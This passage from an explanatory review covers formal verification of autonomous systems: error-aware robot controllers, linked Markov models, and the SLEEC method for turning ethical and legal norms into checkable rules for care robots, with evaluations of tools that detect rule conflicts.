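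The confidence check alone gave almost the same trade-offs as both checks together, and the check for tiny changes helped much less. For the robot, the check for tiny changes had worked slightly better, so engineers can't assume that a check that suits one network will suit another. None of the controllers found by assuming a faultless network met both limits. The checks took at most 110 milliseconds per prediction, which is negligible beside the 30 seconds that United Nations rules allow such a car to establish that its driver is unavailable.

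The network's data came from people in a driving simulator, but the controllers' results were calculated from the model. Drivers might respond differently to the alerts, for example by learning to ignore them.

### An invented example: looking twice

These invented figures show why it helps to separate the outputs. An obstacle is present with probability 0.2, and the network misses 5% of obstacles. If the robot acts on one observation, the risk of a collision is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%.

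Suppose that 80% of outputs pass the checks, whether or not an obstacle is present. The network misses 1% of obstacles when its output passes and 21% when it doesn't. The overall miss rate is still 5%, since 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%. But if the robot looks again until an output passes, the risk falls to 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.2%. This takes 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 looks on average. If the robot has time for only one repeat and must then act on the second output, the risk is 0.36%.

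These results hold only if the looks are independent, and successive camera frames, like those of the stop-sign detector, probably aren't. The DeepDECS robot model also assumes independence. After each short wait, it draws the other machine's course and the network's error again, regardless of their earlier values. But if glare hides an obstacle, the robot might wait a long time, or the image might change just enough to pass the checks while the network still misses the obstacle.

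### When the error rates change

Error rates also depend on where and when the engineers measured them. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a vision system trained in summer that must later work in snow. They accept that DeepDECS's guarantees hold only for the operational domain that the test data represent.

Other researchers responded to this problem in 2025. Conservative methods represent each error rate as a range and judge the system by the worst value in it. This protects against a shortage of test data, although a wide range can make an acceptable system fail verification. It gives little protection against conditions missing from the data, such as snow.

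*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) estimates the errors separately for each environmental condition before putting them into a Markov chain. Suppose a network misses 1% of obstacles in sunshine and 10% in fog. If it is foggy a tenth of the time, the average miss rate is 1.9%, which understates the danger of a trip in fog. Separate estimates avoid this problem, but engineers still need representative data for every condition.

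SADeepDECS, the method in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance* (2025), adapts during operation by updating the network, measuring its errors again and synthesising a new controller when the original data stop being representative. Measuring errors requires examples with known correct answers, which may be scarce just after conditions change. Until enough are available, the robot has to stop or rely on a controller whose guarantee no longer applies.

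### Linking several models

A robot that helps a person with restricted mobility into a coat faces several kinds of uncertainty, and no single type of Markov model suits them all. ULTIMATE, the 2025 framework by Calinescu and colleagues, links models of different types. The dressing robot needs four:

- a model of picking up the coat, which gives the probability of success within 90 seconds;
- a model of perception, which gives the probability of correctly judging whether the person is content;
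- a model of the perception settings, which determines how often to use a fast classifier, a slower but more accurate one, or the fast one with the slower one as a backup;
- a model of the dressing itself, which determines when to dress the person slowly and when quickly, although the person's true state is hidden.

The choice of classifier and the accuracy of perception depend on each other. ULTIMATE finds such circular dependencies, turns them into equations and solves the equations together. It then passes the results to the dressing model and computes the policy with the lowest probability of failure. This took about three seconds for the dressing robot.

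The proof that ULTIMATE gives correct answers assumes that it finds the right solution to each loop. For some types of model, it can only approximate that solution numerically. The models also pass each other single values, so a poor estimate of the classifier's accuracy would carry over into the dressing policy.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ULTIMATE through its Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to give AI quantitative safety guarantees based on explicit models of the world.

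### Supporting tools and related controllers

Several other tools by Calinescu and his co-authors make this kind of analysis more practical. EvoChecker, which ran the search in the driver study, has found near-optimal solutions among more than 10⁸⁶ combinations of settings. RODES searches for designs that still perform well when their parameters vary. ePMC and fPMC derive formulas like those in FACT more quickly. ePMC reuses results for patterns that are common in a particular field, and fPMC splits a large model into fragments. Calinescu has also worked with Mario Gleirscher and others on safety controllers for factory robots, which decide when a robot should slow down, stop or resume as people move around it. Other work applies to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. Engineers first verify a simplified policy against the safety requirements, and the software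 may then learn only within the limits of that policy. A shield, which blocks unsafe actions as they arise, serves the same purpose. Both safeguards depend on a model that correctly identifies which actions are dangerous.

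## How can social, legal and ethical norms become rules that an AI agent is checked against?

A model checker can only check precise requirements, such as "the probability of a collision-free journey is at least 0.9". The principle "respect the user's autonomy" is too general to check because it doesn't specify which of a robot's actions would be respectful, or what the robot should do if the user refuses help that might save their life. Yet international guidance on AI ethics, such as UNESCO's and the OECD's, consists largely of principles this general.

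Calinescu has worked with lawyers, philosophers and other computer scientists to translate such principles into SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. "Empathetic" refers to the empathy designers need to judge how the machine's behaviour will affect people, and does not mean that the machine has feelings.

### From a principle to a rule

Townsend, Paterson, Calinescu and colleagues (2022) explain the method in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* with the example of a robot that helps people dress. They start from several principles, following the philosopher W. D. Ross, whose seven basic duties include justice, keeping faith and not harming others, and have no fixed ranking. To these they add principles from law, professional codes and culture. They argue that they needn't settle whether all of these derive from the single principle of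 benevolence, as a utilitarian would claim, because someone who derives the other principles from benevolence still accepts them as true.

A principle becomes usable through a proxy, something concrete that stands in for it. For example, obtaining the user's assent is a proxy for respecting autonomy. The developers list what the robot can do, and a group of stakeholders, which should include users, carers, lawyers and ethicists, works out how each capability could serve or threaten each proxy. For instance, a camera-based motion sensor threatens privacy more than an infrared one.

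The group then writes a simple rule and looks for cases where it would go wrong. In the paper's main example, the rule is that the robot opens the curtains when the user asks. This respects the user's autonomy but may expose a user who is undressed, so the group adds a defeater, an "unless" clause that suspends or replaces the normal response. If the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. Refusing might badly upset the user, so the group adds a further defeater under which the robot opens the curtains if the user is highly distressed.

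Each defeater ranks one value above another in a particular situation. Here privacy outranks autonomy, and the user's psychological health outranks privacy. Some carers would dispute the second ranking, because distressed people may need protection from exposure more than anyone else. Because the rule is written down, these carers can at least see what they disagree with. Townsend and colleagues describe their method as a "proof of concept" that sets aside many questions of feasibility.

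### The five-stage process

In March 2026, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, extended this method to the whole development of an AI agent. By an agent they mean a system that pursues high-level goals with little human oversight, such as a care robot or a health chatbot. The process has five stages:

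1. Developers specify the agent's capabilities.
2. Stakeholders derive the rules.
3. Software checks the rules for conflicts and other faults, and the stakeholders correct them.
4. Engineers build the rules into the agent's training data and into guardrails, which constrain its actions while it runs.
5. Engineers verify that the agent obeys the rules.

A problem at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. If the rules require something the robot can't do, for example, the developers must add a capability or change the rules.

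The paper's running example is ALMI, a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps the user cook pasta and calls for help if the user falls or there is a fire. Potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define these tasks.

A SLEEC rule has the form "when something happens, then respond", with an optional deadline ("within") and optional defeaters ("unless"). The rule for fires reads:

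`when SmokeDetectorAlarm then CallEmergencySupport within 2 minutes`

The alarm and the call are events. Rules can also refer to measures, which are values the robot reads when it needs them, such as whether the user assents to a call. Under the rule for falls, when the robot detects a person on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call for four minutes.

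### A fall, a fire and an unconscious user

Each rule looks sensible, but the robot cannot always follow them all. Suppose the user falls at 12:00 and refuses help, so the robot may not call until 12:04. If the smoke alarm sounds at 12:01, the robot must call by 12:03, so it has to break a rule. If the alarm sounds at 12:03, the robot has until 12:05 and can call in the last minute. The rules therefore conflict if the alarm sounds less than two minutes after the fall.

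Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the bar on calls to one minute. If the user falls at 12:00, the robot may then call from 12:01, and an alarm at or after 12:00 gives it until at least 12:02. A conflict can still arise if the alarm sounds before the fall and the robot delays. For example, if the alarm sounds at 11:58:30 and the robot has not called by 12:00, its remaining 30 seconds are all within the new bar. A robot that calls immediately avoids this. The guardrail the paper describes also gives the smoke alarm priority over the user's refusal, but the written rules do not.

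The shorter prohibition also protects the user's autonomy less, because after one minute the robot may call for help against the user's wishes even if there is no fire. The software can show that two rules conflict, but people have to decide which value should take priority.

The original fall rule also fails unconscious people, who most need the call. They can't assent, so the rule bars a call for four minutes and requires none afterwards. The revised rule bars the call only if the user is responsive and does not assent. To apply it, the robot needs a new capability to check whether the user is responsive. It might ask "Are you okay?" and use a neural network to detect a response.

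### Checking pairs of rules or the whole set

Two tools can find such faults. SLEEC-TK translates the rules into a process algebra, a mathematical notation for the sequences of events that interacting processes can produce. A model checker then compares the rules two at a time to detect conflicts, such as the one between the fall and the alarm, and redundancies, where obeying one rule always means obeying the other.

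LEGOS-SLEEC translates the whole set of rules into an extended form of first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", and checks whether any course of events can satisfy every rule. Checking the rules together can find conflicts that checking them in pairs would miss. Suppose a hospital robot must examine each patient within five hours of arrival and report the result within five hours of the examination, but must not report it within ten hours of arrival. The robot cannot obey all three rules, but it can obey any two. For example, it can obey the two about reporting by examining the patient late.

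People can also give LEGOS-SLEEC a list of concerns, which are behaviours the rules should prevent, and a list of purposes, which are things the system must still be able to do. The tool then checks whether the rules are insufficient, meaning that they permit a concern, or over-restrictive, meaning that they block a purpose. It can find the fault with the unconscious user this way only if someone has listed helping an unresponsive person as a purpose.

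Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, tested the tool on nine case studies, including ALMI, a drone that detects tree diseases and the system for keeping drivers attentive. Eight people wrote 233 rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They had already reviewed the rules by hand. In under a minute per case study, the tool found these faults:

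| Fault | Number confirmed |
|---|---|
| Rules that conflict in particular situations | 20 |
| Redundant rules | 8 |
| Purposes that the rules blocked | 2 |
| Concerns that the rules failed to prevent | 38 |

The faults in the table add up to 68, although the paper's abstract gives a total of 62. The tool also reported six concerns that the rule-writers rejected as spurious. The conflicts would have been hard to find by hand, because each involved only two or three rules and arose only under a few specific conditions. More than half of the faults were gaps in the rules, and the most common repair was to add a rule.

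This is good evidence that careful people write faulty rules and that software can find many of the faults. However, the eight rule-writers were co-authors of the paper, though they worked separately from the tool's developers, and they did not include the users and carers whom the 2022 method calls for. There was also no control group. The tool does not check for every kind of situation-dependent conflict, so a clean result does not prove that none remain.

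### Using language models to find and explain faults

A logic tool treats the names in a rule as symbols without meaning. If one rule requires a robot to mute notifications when its battery is low and another requires it to send the user a warning, the tool does not detect the conflict. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to suggest relations in meaning between events or measures. Software removed suggestions that contradicted one another, and an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist judged the rest.

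Across the same nine case studies, the model suggested 103 relations, and the judges accepted only 53. For one case, a self-driving car that gives way to emergency vehicles, they accepted six of 25. But the accepted relations exposed 13 further faults (six conflicts and seven redundancies), nine of them in the rules for a hospital triage robot. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes. People would still need to check its suggestions, since a false relation can create a false conflict or hide a real gap.

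In a second experiment, two pairs of experts wrote rules for a phone app for lung patients and a robot for people with dementia. A philosopher and a psychologist, working without guidance, wrote 19 rules with no conflicts or redundancies. A lawyer and a doctor, who followed the guided method without the checking software, wrote 57 rules with 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. The pairs then swapped cases and used both the guidance and the software. They wrote 26 and 28 rules and removed all the faults within about three rounds, but this took at least twice as long as the guided method alone. The experts were again co-authors, and with only two pairs it's hard to separate the effect of the method from differences between the people and the cases. The result still makes sense, because a more thorough set of rules can contain more conflicts and redundancies.

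Language models can also explain the faults. The process-algebra tool reports a conflict as a string of events and clock ticks, which is hard for a lawyer to interpret. In *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025) had a model describe the conflict in ordinary language and suggest two repairs. Two small groups of experts had 25 minutes for each task. Each group resolved all four problem rules with the model's help, but ran out of time after resolving two of four in a different case study without it. The participants liked the explanations, but some of the suggested rules had syntax errors. A trial with two groups can show only that the idea is promising.

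### Checking the agent itself

An agent can break the rules even when they are consistent with each other, so in the verification stage engineers model its behaviour in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot software. A tool then either confirms that the model obeys the rules or produces a sequence of events in which it breaks one.

The 2026 paper illustrates this with a robot designed to finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot continues for three minutes, abandons the task, and takes two more minutes to get the user's assent and call for help. The call comes one minute after the four-minute limit, so the engineers must change the design. Other software can translate a verified RoboChart model into working code.

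Calinescu and colleagues hold that failure at any of the five stages should rule out deployment. They describe a cancelled project as a positive outcome because it keeps a harmful agent from reaching users and may reveal gaps in regulation or technology. They also write that only an approach like theirs can ensure that agents act as a person following the relevant norms would, but this claim is unsupported because the paper does not compare the approach with alternatives.

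The case for stopping is more persuasive, but it leaves out what people would lose without the agent. If a person who lives alone would otherwise have nobody to call an ambulance, a robot with imperfect rules might be better than none. The process has no step for making this comparison.

### Disagreement and incomplete rules

The 2026 paper lists disagreement among stakeholders as one possible reason for cancelling a project. Townsend and colleagues were less concerned about disagreement in 2022. They wrote that a lack of consensus should not count as failure, and that people may have to live with some deep moral conflicts and agree on a policy for how to proceed. If every disagreement could stop a project, one determined objector could veto it. Calinescu and colleagues call for better methods of deliberation, and for training that teaches engineers about norms and teaches lawyers and ethicists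 what AI can do.

*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025), which Calinescu also co-authored, describes one such method. In its example, a user refuses medication from a care robot. Respect for autonomy favours accepting the refusal, while preventing harm may favour giving the medication, depending on how urgent it is. Stakeholders map the choice on a decision ladder, a diagram from psychology that breaks a decision into levels of information processing. They also use John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", choosing as if they did not know their own place in society and might turn out to be the patient. They then write the result as a rule with defeaters.

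People, rather than the robot, make the moral choice, and they do so in advance. The authors do not claim that the choice is correct. Their method clearly records how people reached the decision, which helps anyone who wants to challenge it, but it can't guarantee agreement.

Stakeholders also can't foresee every situation. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) notes that what is obviously reasonable to a person can be very hard to write down as requirements. Both the 2022 and 2026 papers quote Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. Townsend and colleagues reply that the rules don't have to be complete, since people can always add another defeater. They suggest stopping when further work no longer increases confidence in the rules. But a group may feel confident only because nobody in it has thought of the unconscious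 user. The 2026 paper lists formal criteria for stopping as an open problem.

Other researchers have adopted SLEEC rules while recognising this limit. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) translates the rules into a precise logic that standard reasoning software can use, but adds that an ethical review of the whole system is still essential.

### Recognising assent and adapting to users

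In a SLEEC rule, the user either assents or does not. A real robot has to infer assent from speech or behaviour, and it will sometimes be wrong. If it mistakes an unconscious user's groan for a response, it will treat the user as responsive but unwilling under the revised fall rule. That rule then forbids the robot to call for a minute and never requires it to call after that, so the robot could let the person die without breaking the rule.

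The rule-checking tools assume the measures are accurate and don't include error rates, as DeepDECS does in its models. Engineers could combine the two methods to calculate how often a misreading would lead to a missed call, but the five-stage process does not include this. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) represents SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. The rules can then reflect how distressed someone is, for example, but this doesn't show how often the robot misjudges such matters of degree.

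Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that inferring a user's intentions can take more computing power than a robot has. Engineers must also decide how often the robot should check that consent still holds, because consent may last for days or weeks while the robot updates its sensor readings many times a second.

Norms also differ between users, and developers may not know a user's preferences before deployment. Because the guardrails are separate from the agent's main control software, developers can update them without fully retraining the agent. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) likewise applies SLEEC rules while a system runs. Judging by the 2024 study, checking a changed set of rules takes under a minute, so frequent updates seem feasible. It is harder to make the agent notice that a user's norms differ and to preserve the earlier guarantees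 when its behaviour changes.

### Agents built on language models

The verification stage is hardest to apply to agents built on large language models. A RoboChart model describes behaviour that engineers have designed. A language model's next action depends on billions of learned weights and whatever text it has just received, so engineers have no comparable design to model.

They could instead model the guardrails and prove that these block forbidden actions. This is practical for an action with a clear interface, such as placing an emergency call. It is much harder for the health chatbot that Calinescu and colleagues mention, which must adapt its content and tone to the user's culture and disabilities. Software would first have to judge whether each reply was appropriate, and that judgement could be wrong.

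The authors suggest testing agents in digital twins, which are detailed simulations of an agent and its surroundings. They say more research is needed to link these simulations formally to the SLEEC rules.
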